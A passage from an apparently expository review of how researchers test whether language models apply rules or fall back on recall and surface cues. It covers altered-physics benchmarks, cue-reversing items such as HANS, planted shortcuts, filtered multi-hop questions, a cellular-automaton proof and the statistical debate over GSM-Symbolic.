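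Later work includes some of these tasks in larger collections. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), for instance, includes addition in the same bases. Gaps as large as GPT-4's would be surprising in a current model on questions this short, since OpenAI's o1 already scored about equally on McCoy and colleagues' common and rare tasks in 2024. Many newer tests are harder because the model is told only that the rule has changed and has to find the new one.

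### Altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests models on altered versions of twelve laws of physics, including Newton's law of gravitation and Hooke's law for springs. The prompt includes a warning that the laws of the simulated universe may differ from ours. The model then runs experiments by choosing input values, such as two masses and a distance, and receives the result the altered law produces.

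Zheng and colleagues alter a law by representing its formula as a tree of operations and changing one part at a time. They may replace one operation with another, such as multiplication with addition, or change a number, such as an exponent. Changing an exponent would normally leave the two sides of the equation with different units, so they give the law's physical constant new units to compensate. An easy law has one or two changes, and each step up, to medium and then to hard, adds one or two more.

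The table shows one series of changes to the law of gravitation, where F is the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. The last two columns show the results a model would get if it started with two masses of 1 unit and doubled one quantity.

| Version | Law | Doubling one mass | Doubling the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | F = G m₁m₂/r² | Force × 2 | Force ÷ 4 |
| Easy | F = G′ m₁m₂/r^1.5 | Force × 2 | Force ÷ 2.83 |
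| Medium | F = G′ (m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 | Force × 4 | Force ÷ 2.83 |
| Hard | F = G′ (m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 | Force × 2.25 | Force ÷ 2.83 |

Three such series for each of the twelve laws give 108 altered laws. Each appears in three settings, for 324 tasks in all. In the first setting, the experiment returns the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system. To study the speed of sound, for example, a model may only be able to measure how long an echo takes to return from a wall. The prompt supplies the other principles involved, in this case that the time is twice the distance divided by the speed. The model has to work backwards from the time to the speed and then to the law. It can run up to ten rounds of experiments with twenty sets of inputs in each.

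An answer counts as correct if it has the right mathematical form, whatever the values of its constants. GPT-5, the best of the eleven models, averaged 75.9% overall.

| GPT-5, without code tools | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
| Complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 65.4%. The three models that were not trained to reason at length all averaged below 10%. These were 2025 models, and several newer generations have since replaced them.

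### When a code tool lowers the score

In a second run, the models could also write and execute Python programs. The weaker models generally scored higher with this tool. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 8.9% to 13.3%, and on the speed-of-sound laws alone, GPT-4.1-mini rose from 13.9% to 75.0%. Models that had scored above 40% without the tool scored lower with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9%, and GPT-5 fell from 75.9% to 73.3%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs.

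Zheng and colleagues suggest that weaker models used the tool for arithmetic they would have got wrong without it, while stronger ones used it to refine a formula too early. About 69% of GPT-5-mini's code fitted formulas to data, compared with 26% of GPT-4.1's. A formula of the wrong form can fit fairly well once a program has tuned its constants, and a model may then stop looking for a better one. Zheng and colleagues also counted words such as "alternatively" and "what if" in the written reasoning of two models. These words became rarer in Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was given the tool, and stayed about as common in Qwen3-235B, whose score rose. They rightly treat this evidence as only suggestive, because the words a model writes may not closely reflect how it searches.

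### Rewriting an equation without changing it

LLM-SRBench, another set of problems from 2025, takes a gentler approach in one of its parts. It presents 111 known equations in unfamiliar forms, usually by asking for a different quantity. A textbook might give the average energy E of a driven oscillator as

E = ¼ m x² (ω² + ω₀²),

where m is the mass, x the amplitude, and ω and ω₀ the driving and natural frequencies. The problem asks for the mass instead, so the answer is

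m = 4E / [x² (ω² + ω₀²)].

Rewriting an equation doesn't change the physics, so a model that remembers the original can rearrange it without looking at any data. To measure how often this happens, Zheng and colleagues gave models descriptions of the variables but no data. GPT-4.1 found 35.1% of the equations and the small reasoning model o4-mini found 34.2%, while GPT-3.5 had found 2.1% in the original study. Rewriting therefore became much less effective at preventing recall as models improved, and a model's good score on these problems has to be compared with its score without the data.

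In the same check on NewtonBench, none of the three models tested gave a correct answer, even with a hint that the law had changed. GPT-4.1 guessed that gravity might fall with the cube of the distance, but the target was the medium law in the table above. A model might occasionally guess an easy law by luck, but recall cannot explain a score like GPT-5's.

### What remains when recall cannot supply the answer

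A model can still use part of what it remembers. Suppose it assumes that a force law is a constant multiplied by powers of the two masses and the distance. It then needs only four experiments to find the law, one as a baseline and three that each double one of the masses or the distance. If doubling a quantity multiplies the force by 4, that quantity's exponent is 2. Seven of the nine altered gravitation laws in NewtonBench have this form. The other two contain a sum of masses, so the apparent exponent changes as the masses grow, and a few more measurements would show that the assumed form is wrong.

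For such laws, discovery is close to routine curve fitting. PySR, a conventional program that searches for formulas that fit a set of numbers, did about as well as, or better than, the models not trained to reason at length when the laws were presented alone. It found 83.3% of the easy speed-of-sound laws but none of the hard ones. All the reasoning models beat PySR across the twelve domains, so they were doing something it could not, at least on the harder laws.

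A model can score low on altered laws for reasons other than reliance on recall. GPT-5 found 87.5% of the hard laws when they stood alone and 40.3% of the same laws inside a complex system. The laws were equally unfamiliar in both settings, so the difference must come from the extra work of isolating them. But sometimes a wrong answer points to recall. In one transcript, a model trying to find an altered heat law ran out of ideas and submitted the textbook formula, which it called the "most straightforward and universally recognized form".

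*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) adds a control that NewtonBench lacks, a scene with ordinary physics to compare with fourteen scenes that each change one law. The comparison can show how much harder the altered scenes are, but it cannot by itself show why, since a model may describe the ordinary scene from memory. In *PhysGym*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) instead vary how much prior knowledge the model receives about a system.

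### Worlds without a familiar template

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) object in *DiscoverPhysics* that NewtonBench shifts the parameters of known laws but keeps their general form. This is slightly overstated, since some of the harder laws replace a product with a sum. Their broader objection is sound, because NewtonBench gives the model the relevant quantities from the start, and identifying them is often the difficult part of research.

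The test uses 22 simulated worlds in which particles move under unusual forces. Some worlds contain invisible particles, some have a force that changes over time, and others have extra dimensions. The model places test particles, tracks where they go, and then submits a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. To pass, the model must predict the positions of new particles with an error below 10% of the natural variation in those positions. Its explanation must also score at least 0.9 out of 1 when another language model marks it against a rubric written by people.

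In tests published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% in five. The best openly available model passed 9.1% in five attempts. The strongest models usually failed where something important was hidden, such as a third kind of particle.

Scoring predictions and explanations separately shows whether a model can predict correctly without having found the rule. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 had the higher average explanation score, though the difference of 0.61 to 0.59 is too small to mean much. Varying the number of experiments gave better evidence. Beyond four rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving, but its explanations did not improve significantly. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on one kind of law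 early and then adjust the numbers in it. People in DeLosh and colleagues' experiments could likewise predict well from straight lines without knowing the function.

### Measuring recall and discovery on the same problems

The newest of these tests measures recall directly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, collected 118 problems from current research in six sciences. For each, they took a published formula and added something new that still made scientific sense. For example, a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake might gain a term for the energy that the rock absorbs along the way. A simulator produced data from the altered formula, with noise based on the real measurements, and the LLM chose which data to collect.

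A model scores 0.5 for finding the published formula, 0.75 for finding most of the additions as well, and 1 for finding the whole altered law. GPT-6 averaged 72.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 58.7% and GPT-5.5 58.3%. Several other models averaged about 50%, which a model could get by submitting the published formula every time. The average is therefore a poor measure of discovery. A better one is the share of problems on which a model found the whole altered law, which ranged from 0% for the old GPT-4o-mini to 42% for GPT-6.

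Huang and colleagues separately asked all fourteen models to write each published formula from only a description of its variables. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of a model's five attempts matched it. Every model recalled the formula for 11 problems, and no model did for 46. Models found at least the published formula in 92% of the simulated worlds for the first group and 61% for the second. In both groups, they found the complete altered law between 12% and 13% of the time. GPT-6 found it in 39% of the problems in the second group, close to its overall rate.

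So recall helps a model find the part of the law that already existed, but helps little with the rest. This is the most direct evidence so far that success on an altered law can require more than recall, and that the strongest models sometimes manage it. The audit may miss some recall, because a model might recognise a formula after seeing some data even if it could not write it down beforehand.

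Recalling a published formula may also keep models from finding what was added to it. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all fourteen models found the published formula and none found the addition. They may have stopped once they reached something familiar, or the noise may have hidden the extra term. If familiarity makes models stop early, they should go beyond the published formula more often when they could not have recalled it, and the averages fit this prediction. Among runs that got at least as far as the published formula, about 14% found the complete law on problems where every model could recall the formula, compared with about 20% where none could. However, the 14% figure rests on only 11 problems, and the two groups were not matched for the difficulty of the additions.

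## Making the cue point to the wrong answer

Altering the rule by instruction works only with a learner that can follow instructions. With any other learner, the tester can leave the rule alone and change how often the cue agrees with it. Take the restaurant reviews again, with the cue "positive if the review mentions ambiance". Suppose that half the reviews are positive and that the cue gives the right answer for 80 in every 100. The tester can then do one of three things:

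- *Remove* the cue by deleting every mention of ambiance. A learner that relies on the cue now answers "negative" every time and is right for half the reviews.
- *Balance* the cue by choosing reviews so that ambiance comes up equally often in positive and negative ones. The cue is still there but carries no information, so the learner is again right half the time.
- *Reverse* the cue by keeping only reviews for which it gives the wrong answer, such as "Gloomy ambiance, and the fish was off". These are *cue-reversing items*, and the learner gets all of them wrong.

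Many learners apply the rule to some items and follow the cue on the rest. If a learner applies the rule to a share r of the items, and the cue is right on a share p of the rest, its expected accuracy is r + (1 − r)p. On cue-reversing items p is 0, so the expected accuracy is r.

| Learner | Held-out test | Cue removed | Cue balanced | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the cue | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
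| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Uses the rule on 40% of items and the cue on the rest | 88% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Uses the rule, with random errors on 20% of items | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Only the reversed test gives all four learners different scores. The first and last learners score the same on the held-out test, and the first scores the same as a guesser on the balanced test. Removing the cue may also delete words the rule depends on.

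### Arguments with the claim negated

The best-known use of balancing was a 2019 test of BERT, so its scores are out of date. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task in which the learner reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two further statements makes the argument work. BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average for untrained people. This was suspicious because the arguments depend on knowledge of the world and BERT had only 1,210 of them to learn from.

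One cue was the word "not". In 64% of the arguments, only one of the two statements contained it, and that statement was the right choice 61% of the time. A learner that picked the statement with "not" in those cases and guessed in the rest would score about 57% over the whole data set, but only 51.5% on the test portion, so this cue alone cannot explain BERT's score. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues. They also trained BERT on the pairs of statements alone, with no claim or reason, and its best run still scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, so they concluded that cues explained BERT's entire 77%. That sum is shaky because the gains come from the best of many runs, and typical runs did worse with the extra text than without it.

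The balanced test is much better evidence. For each argument, the researchers added a copy with the claim negated, which swaps the right and wrong choices. The table gives one of their examples, slightly reworded.

| | Original | Negated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's monopoly is not harmful | Google's monopoly is harmful |
| Reason | Nobody has to search with Google | Nobody has to search with Google |
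| Right choice | Rival sites do not send their users to Google | Rival sites all send their users to Google |
| Wrong choice | Rival sites all send their users to Google | Rival sites do not send their users to Google |

A learner that looks only at the two statements picks the same one both times, so it gets exactly one of each pair right and scores 50%. This holds however subtle its cue is, and the tester does not need to know the cue. After training on the original arguments, BERT averaged 50% on this test, and its best run scored 53%. By the formula above, even that run would have used the rule on only about 7% of the items.

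Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The result supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because a learner that weighed the reasons but overlooked the "not" in a claim would also score 50%. The result does show that BERT's choices hardly depended on the claim being argued for.

The tester also has to balance the right part of the data. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, had already reported adding mirrored copies to the training set alone. The neural networks of the time then did no better than guessing, and the researchers took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task by looking at words. BERT later did so on the unbalanced data. Training BERT on the negated copies as well raised its score above chance, but Niven and Kao attributed this to cues that combined words in the claim with words in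 the statements. As in the squarefree example, retraining gave the learner a chance to find a replacement cue.

### Sentences that share words but not meaning

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reversed a cue instead. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A learner could get this right by noticing that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. But it would then also wrongly say that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

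The cue works well on MNLI, the usual training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. In 2,419 of them, the second sentence uses only words from the first, and "implies" is the right answer for 2,158 (89%) of those. To separate the cue from the rule, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from 30 sentence templates. In this test, called HANS, the cue gives the wrong answer for half the pairs. HANS covers three versions of the cue, and the table gives BERT's accuracy on each.

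| The learner assumes that a sentence implies | Example where this fails | Cue right | Cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor": the doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced": the actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran": the artist slept | 98% | 16% |

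BERT scored 84% on MNLI's held-out test set. Its average over all of HANS was about 55%, which on its own would look like guessing. Splitting the scores by correct label shows that BERT labeled nearly every HANS example as entailment, as a learner relying on the cue would.

The items might simply be hard, so the researchers also tested people. They recruited volunteers online and excluded more than half for failing simple control questions. The remaining volunteers were right 76% of the time, and three linguists averaged 97%. The volunteers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, with 75% right where the cue worked and 77% where it failed, so difficulty alone would not produce errors as lopsided as BERT's.

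BERT scored 0% on the pairs that only swapped subject and object. But other research had found that BERT did well on a grammar task that requires telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues thought that it had the necessary information and that MNLI did too little to train it to use that information.

Some newer models do much better. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports results on 300 HANS items for small recent models that output a decision directly. Two models with under a billion parameters were right on only 16% and 21% of the items where the third cue in the table fails, while models with 3 billion or more scored between 73% and 95%. Another model, Gemma4-8B, erred in the opposite direction when it had to answer in a fixed format. It was right for only 43.3% of the pairs where the answer was "implies" but 98.7% of those where it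 was "does not imply", so it would have seemed almost perfect on a test with only cue-reversing items.

Deleting words from sentence pairs gives results that are harder to interpret. According to *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI when all the nouns were missing, and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. Without nouns a reader has little to reason about, so some of these answers probably came from cues in the remaining words or from memory of the test items. The lost accuracy is less informative, because deleting the nouns removes meaning along with any cues they carried. Deletion can also make a model favour one answer. In one case, a model kept only 22% of its above-chance performance when measured by raw accuracy, but 49% after correcting for this preference.

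### Training on cue-reversing items

A natural remedy is to add cue-reversing items to the training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, about 8% of MNLI's size, and BERT then scored 100% in all six categories. BERT could have done this by memorising the 30 templates, so they retrained it several times, each time holding out six templates for testing.

Some of the learning carried over. BERT had been right for 8% of pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not imply that they did. After training on other templates, it was right for 84%. Passive sentences show how this can go wrong:

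| Extra training | Passives that imply the second sentence | Passives that do not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Includes only passives that do not imply it | 0% | Not withheld |
| Includes only passives that do imply it | Not withheld | 0% |

Each time, BERT seems to have given every passive sentence the answer that passives had in its extra training. In the second row, this replaced a cue that happened to work for the withheld sentences with one that failed on all of them.

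Correcting for known cues also has limits. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for cues in training data, followed by training that discounts them. This raised BERT's accuracy from about 10% to 54% on the HANS pairs where the first cue fails, and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by less than one point. The results varied greatly between runs, and 54% is still near chance.

Whether a learner picks up a cue depends on which combinations of features it sees. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) illustrates this with invented categories in which green objects are "daxes", purple objects are "feps" and shape is irrelevant. The test object is always a green circle.

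| Condition | Training objects | Learner using the simplest rule | Learner using overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either answer | Either answer |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Both diamonds, plus purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either answer |

In the first condition, colour and shape always agree, so the answer shows only which feature the learner prefers. The purple circle in the third condition should not affect a learner with the colour rule, which already classifies it correctly, but it gives a learner that relies on similarity a reason to call circles feps. The drop in accuracy from the second condition to the third therefore measures reliance on similarity.

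Dasgupta and colleagues ran this test on film reviews, with the word "film" in place of shape and the reviewer's opinion in place of colour. A small neural network trained without the word classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. When its training data also included reviews with "film", all expressing the opposite opinion from the test reviews, it scored 30%. In the cue-conflict condition it scored 20%, so the word was easier for it to learn than the opinion.

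In two other tasks, they built training sets that included every combination but kept the same correlation between the irrelevant feature and the answer as under partial exposure. Accuracy stayed much closer to the zero-shot level. The strength of a cue's correlation is thus a poor predictor of how much the cue lowers accuracy. Removing training data sometimes even improved accuracy. A network learning to tell men from women in celebrity photographs scored 60% on blond men when its training data contained blond women but no blond men, and 75% when the data contained no blond people.

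### Planting a shortcut in a reasoning model

Testers usually have to guess which cues a model has learned, unless they plant one themselves. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* with COCONUT, a method in which a language model feeds its internal numerical states back into itself instead of writing out intermediate steps. Supporters of such "latent reasoning" hope it gives the benefits of step-by-step work with less computation.

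The researchers retrained Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on questions that require combining several facts. In one version of the training data, each question came with a passage of at least 400 words about the correct answer. The passage described the answer at length without revealing that it answered the question. The approximate scores were:

| Training | Test passage about the right answer | No passage | Test passage about a wrong answer |
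|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages | Just over 60% | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |
| With passages about the right answer | Nearly 100% | 13% | Nearly 0% |

The model trained with passages had learned to name whatever the passage was about. When the passage described a wrong answer, nearly all the model's errors were that answer. In the middle column, it also did far worse than the other model even though nothing misled it, so it had learned the shortcut instead of a skill it could otherwise have acquired.

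A weaker cue was harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on multiple-choice questions in which option C was correct about 75% of the time, then tested it on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the options. Accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original questions. The first model had apparently used C mainly as a fallback for questions it could not answer.

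The experiments do not establish whether latent reasoning encouraged the shortcuts. In the test with misleading passages, the share of shortcut errors rose from 20% after the first round of training to almost 100% after the second, when latent steps began to replace written ones. But the second round also gave the model more time to learn the cue, and the researchers report no matching run that kept the written steps throughout. They acknowledge that their explanation is largely speculative.

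### Excluding shortcuts from two-step questions

Nobody can plant or balance cues in the training data of a finished commercial model, and outsiders usually cannot inspect that data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore selected questions for which the likely shortcuts should not exist. They were concerned with questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended route goes from Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States. But a model could skip these steps, because her name often appears near "United States" in ordinary text and the United States is a good guess for many questions about countries.

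They excluded such cases in several steps:

1. They chose pairs of facts that are well known separately but that people rarely combine, and dropped names that give the answer away, such as the University of Washington for a question about its country.
2. They searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting name and answer appeared together in any of them. About 100,000 candidate questions shrank to 7,232.
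3. They asked each model the same question with the name left out ("in the year the person was born"). If the model still gave the right answer, they did not count its success on the full question.
4. They scored a model only on questions for which it knew both separate facts, and excluded answers in which it wrote out the intermediate one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4% of the remaining questions correctly and GPT-4o 7.6%. On comparable questions without these precautions, scores were about three times higher on average. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the gap shows how much an unfiltered test can overstate this ability.

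Accuracy varied widely with the type of intermediate fact. The two models were right more than 80% of the time when it was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. Questions that go through a year make up 96% of the set, so they largely determine the overall score. The result for countries is more surprising because it suggests that models can combine some facts without writing out the steps, although it rests on at most 166 questions. When allowed to write out the steps, GPT-4o scored 93%.

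The filter in the second step covers only documents that Yang and colleagues could search. They checked it against Google results, and the high scores for countries persisted. The third step may make scores too low, because it discards only correct answers. A model that works out "United States" loses credit if it would also have guessed that answer. OLMo 7B, a small model, has public training data, so they could check the exact text. At some point in training, it correctly answered 13 of 110 usable questions whose starting name and answer had never appeared together in its training text.

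### A rule entry whose neighbours all mislead

Filtering can remove the cues a tester thinks of, but a learner may still succeed because a new item resembles old ones in some other way. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a task in which relying on resemblance provably gives the wrong answer.

The task is to predict a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update together at each step by a fixed rule. In Gray's main experiment, a cell's next value is the XOR of its own value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule is a table with eight entries. Gray trained small two-layer transformers on this task and withheld one entry by never scoring their predictions for cells where that pattern occurred. For example, the withheld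 pattern might be 111, for which the right answer is 1.

| Patterns in the training data | Cells that differ from 111 | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 011, 101, 110 | One | 0 |
| 001, 010, 100 | Two | 1 |
| 000 | Three | 0 |

Changing one cell always switches the count between odd and even, so the three closest patterns all have the wrong answer. A learner therefore fails if it copies the closest pattern's answer or takes a vote among the closest three (3 to 0 for the wrong answer), the closest five (3 to 2) or all seven (4 to 3).

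Giving closer patterns more weight does not help. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of patterns that differ in one, two and three cells, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0. The vote for the right answer minus the vote for the wrong one is

3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃.

Since w₂ is at most w₁, this is never above zero, so the best possible outcome is a tie. The same argument works whichever of the eight entries is missing. Gray proves similar results for several standard statistical methods, including decision trees. The proofs concern similarity between the patterns as given. If each pattern were first labelled "odd" or "even", the withheld one would be closest to patterns with the right answer, but choosing those labels requires already knowing the rule.

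The training data still contained indirect evidence about the missing entry. The transformers had to predict four steps in a row, each from their own previous prediction. A wrong value for a withheld cell caused errors nearby at the next step, and training did score many of those errors. Gray checked that the missing entry can't be determined from one step but can always be determined from two.

The next table shows how often this indirect evidence was enough. The wider rule depends on five cells, so its rule table has 32 entries, and Gray withheld eight of them. A run counts as a success if the transformer predicts at least 70% of the withheld cells correctly.

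| Rule | Training | Successful runs | Average accuracy on withheld cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | Four steps, 50 passes through the data, all eight entries tried | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
| XOR | Four steps, 220 passes, six entries tried | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
| Wider rule | Four steps, passing on probabilities | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Wider rule | Four steps, rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
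| Wider rule | One step only | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

The six entries in the second row are the ones that never succeeded in the shorter training. For those entries, longer training changed the result from 0 of 60 to 47 of 60. An experimenter who had stopped at 50 passes might have reported that transformers cannot learn them. The other two entries account for all eight early successes, and Gray did not train them for longer. (The XOR runs also passed on probabilities.)

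With the wider rule, a transformer trained on one step did no better than always giving the most common withheld value, which would score 62.5%. This suggests that the later steps carried the information, but it supports the XOR result only indirectly, because the proof that similarity must fail does not cover the wider rule.

A withheld XOR entry has only two possible answers, so a learner that settled on one at random would succeed in about half its runs. The transformer succeeded in 47 of 60, well above half, and its failures have a pattern that chance does not explain. Its accuracy on the withheld cells stayed near 0%, as expected of a learner relying on similarity, until it was right on about 85% of the other cells, and then rose sharply. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, received the same inputs and training answers. It got all the visible patterns right but less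 than 1% of the withheld ones.

Gray presents the result as an existence proof against the claim, which some people have argued for, that transformers can by design only interpolate between similar training examples. One transformer that reliably does something else refutes that claim, even if many others fail. A defender could reply that the transformer does interpolate, but between its own internal representations. Random forests can predict the withheld answers from those representations with at least 94% accuracy, which supports this reply. Gray answers that the transformer had to construct the representations, since the same method scored 0% on the raw patterns.

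Gray's existence proof doesn't show how often transformers infer a missing rule. The transformers had two layers and a very simple world in which every consequence of the rule was exact. A large language model's training text is noisier, and nobody can say in general whether it determines a missing rule the way two steps of the automaton do. The missing entry was also not entirely unseen, since its effects were in the data. The result therefore gives little reason to change their mind to someone who thinks large models mostly rely on similarity but accepts that they could do otherwise.

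The training method also differs, because language models usually learn from the real preceding text instead of their own earlier predictions. A second experiment by Gray came closer to how language models are trained. Small transformers learned to identify and write down which two operations, out of seven, had produced a set of numbers. Gray withheld each of the 49 possible ordered pairs in turn. The transformers averaged 41.8% on the withheld pair, and the best similarity method averaged 4.3%, though there is no proof that similarity methods must fail on this task.

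## Rewriting familiar problems

The task was built so that Gray could prove that similarity gives the wrong answer. Most tests instead use existing problems, which may have appeared with their solutions in a language model's training data. A tester can edit such a problem slightly and check whether the model's answer changes when it should. Unlike an altered-rule task, the edited problem still follows the ordinary rules of arithmetic and language.

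Some edits to a familiar problem change only names, numbers or wording, so the same method still works. Others change a detail so that the familiar method or answer no longer applies. Suppose the original problem is "Pens cost $3 each. How much do 4 pens cost?" The table shows how four learners would respond to three edits.

| Learner | Reworded | "5 pens" instead of "4 pens" | "Every fourth pen is free" added |
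|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer, but only for the exact text | A guess | A guess | A guess |
| Recognises the problem and recalls its answer | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Recognises the problem and recalls its method | $12 | $15 | $12 |
| Works out what the question requires | $12 | $15 | $9 |

Only the last edit distinguishes the last two learners. But a wrong answer to that edit is hard to interpret by itself, because the new problem may be harder, or any change may confuse the learner. If the learner can solve a problem after a method-preserving edit of about the same size, confusion from any change becomes an unlikely explanation. Using both edits also helps identify a learner that suspects a catch in every problem, since it might do well on the last edit but badly on the others.

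Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, edited school arithmetic problems in two ways. They tested three small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on problems that each model could solve at least once in ten attempts without writing out its reasoning. After the researchers changed one number in the English versions, the models still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts for 27–32% of the problems. The share fell to 16–25% when the models could write out their reasoning. Both ranges probably overstate how often the models recalled memorized answers, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged.

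The models solved 70% to 86% of the reworded problems without written reasoning and at least 99% with it, so they did not depend much on the exact text. The number edit was also necessary because rewording cannot detect a learner that recognises a problem in new words and recalls the answer.

### Fifty versions of a hundred questions

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test that changes problems without changing the method for solving them. The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. In one question, a collection of 62 toys contains 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, so the number of balls is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. The template lets each number vary within a range, under conditions that keep the problem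 sensible. The researchers generated 50 versions of every template, making 50 tests of 100 questions each.

The researchers tested 25 models, all now obsolete. The table shows some of the scores. For the last column, they also added a clause meant to be irrelevant to the answer.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
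| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most models averaged lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training, and that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

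### How much scores vary by chance

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, independently of the others. Its number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution. With N questions and a probability p of success, the variance is N × p × (1 − p), which here is

100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 3 questions. The model will score between 84 and 96 on about 97% of such tests. If it takes 50 tests, its best and worst scores will typically be 13 or 14 points apart, even though its ability never changes.

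*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) made this objection to *GSM-Symbolic*. Gemma2-9B averaged 79.1%. At that average, the same calculation predicts a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst scores, so the observed spread needs no special explanation. Real scores vary less than the calculation predicts, probably because a model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others. A model that always solves 80 templates and has an even chance of solving each of the other 20 also averages 90%, but its standard deviation is only 2.2.

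Chance also affects the comparison between original and new questions. If a model with 90% accuracy takes two separate tests of 100 questions, each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9), or about 4.2 points. Averaging over 50 new tests makes the new score much more precise, but there is still only one original test, so the standard deviation of the difference falls only to about 3 points. Even then, a drop of 5 points could be due to chance.

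Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact, which makes small drops look significant. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. To look for a general trend, they picked one model from each family, so that near-copies would not count as separate evidence. They found weak evidence of an overall drop.

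Two of the four significant differences may be errors in the published table. The table lists the same score on the new questions for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version (25.6%), and for the two versions of Llama-3 8B (74.6%). The scores on the original questions differ within each pair, so at least one of the new scores in each pair looks like a copy.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question will get it right whatever names it contains, so a model's answers should not depend on chance. When only the names were changed, Gemma2-9B failed some questions whose originals it had solved. These failures are fair grounds for calling the model unreliable, because names do not affect the arithmetic. They are weaker evidence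 that it lacked the method, because a learner that knows the method but sometimes slips would also be inconsistent.

### Were the new numbers harder?

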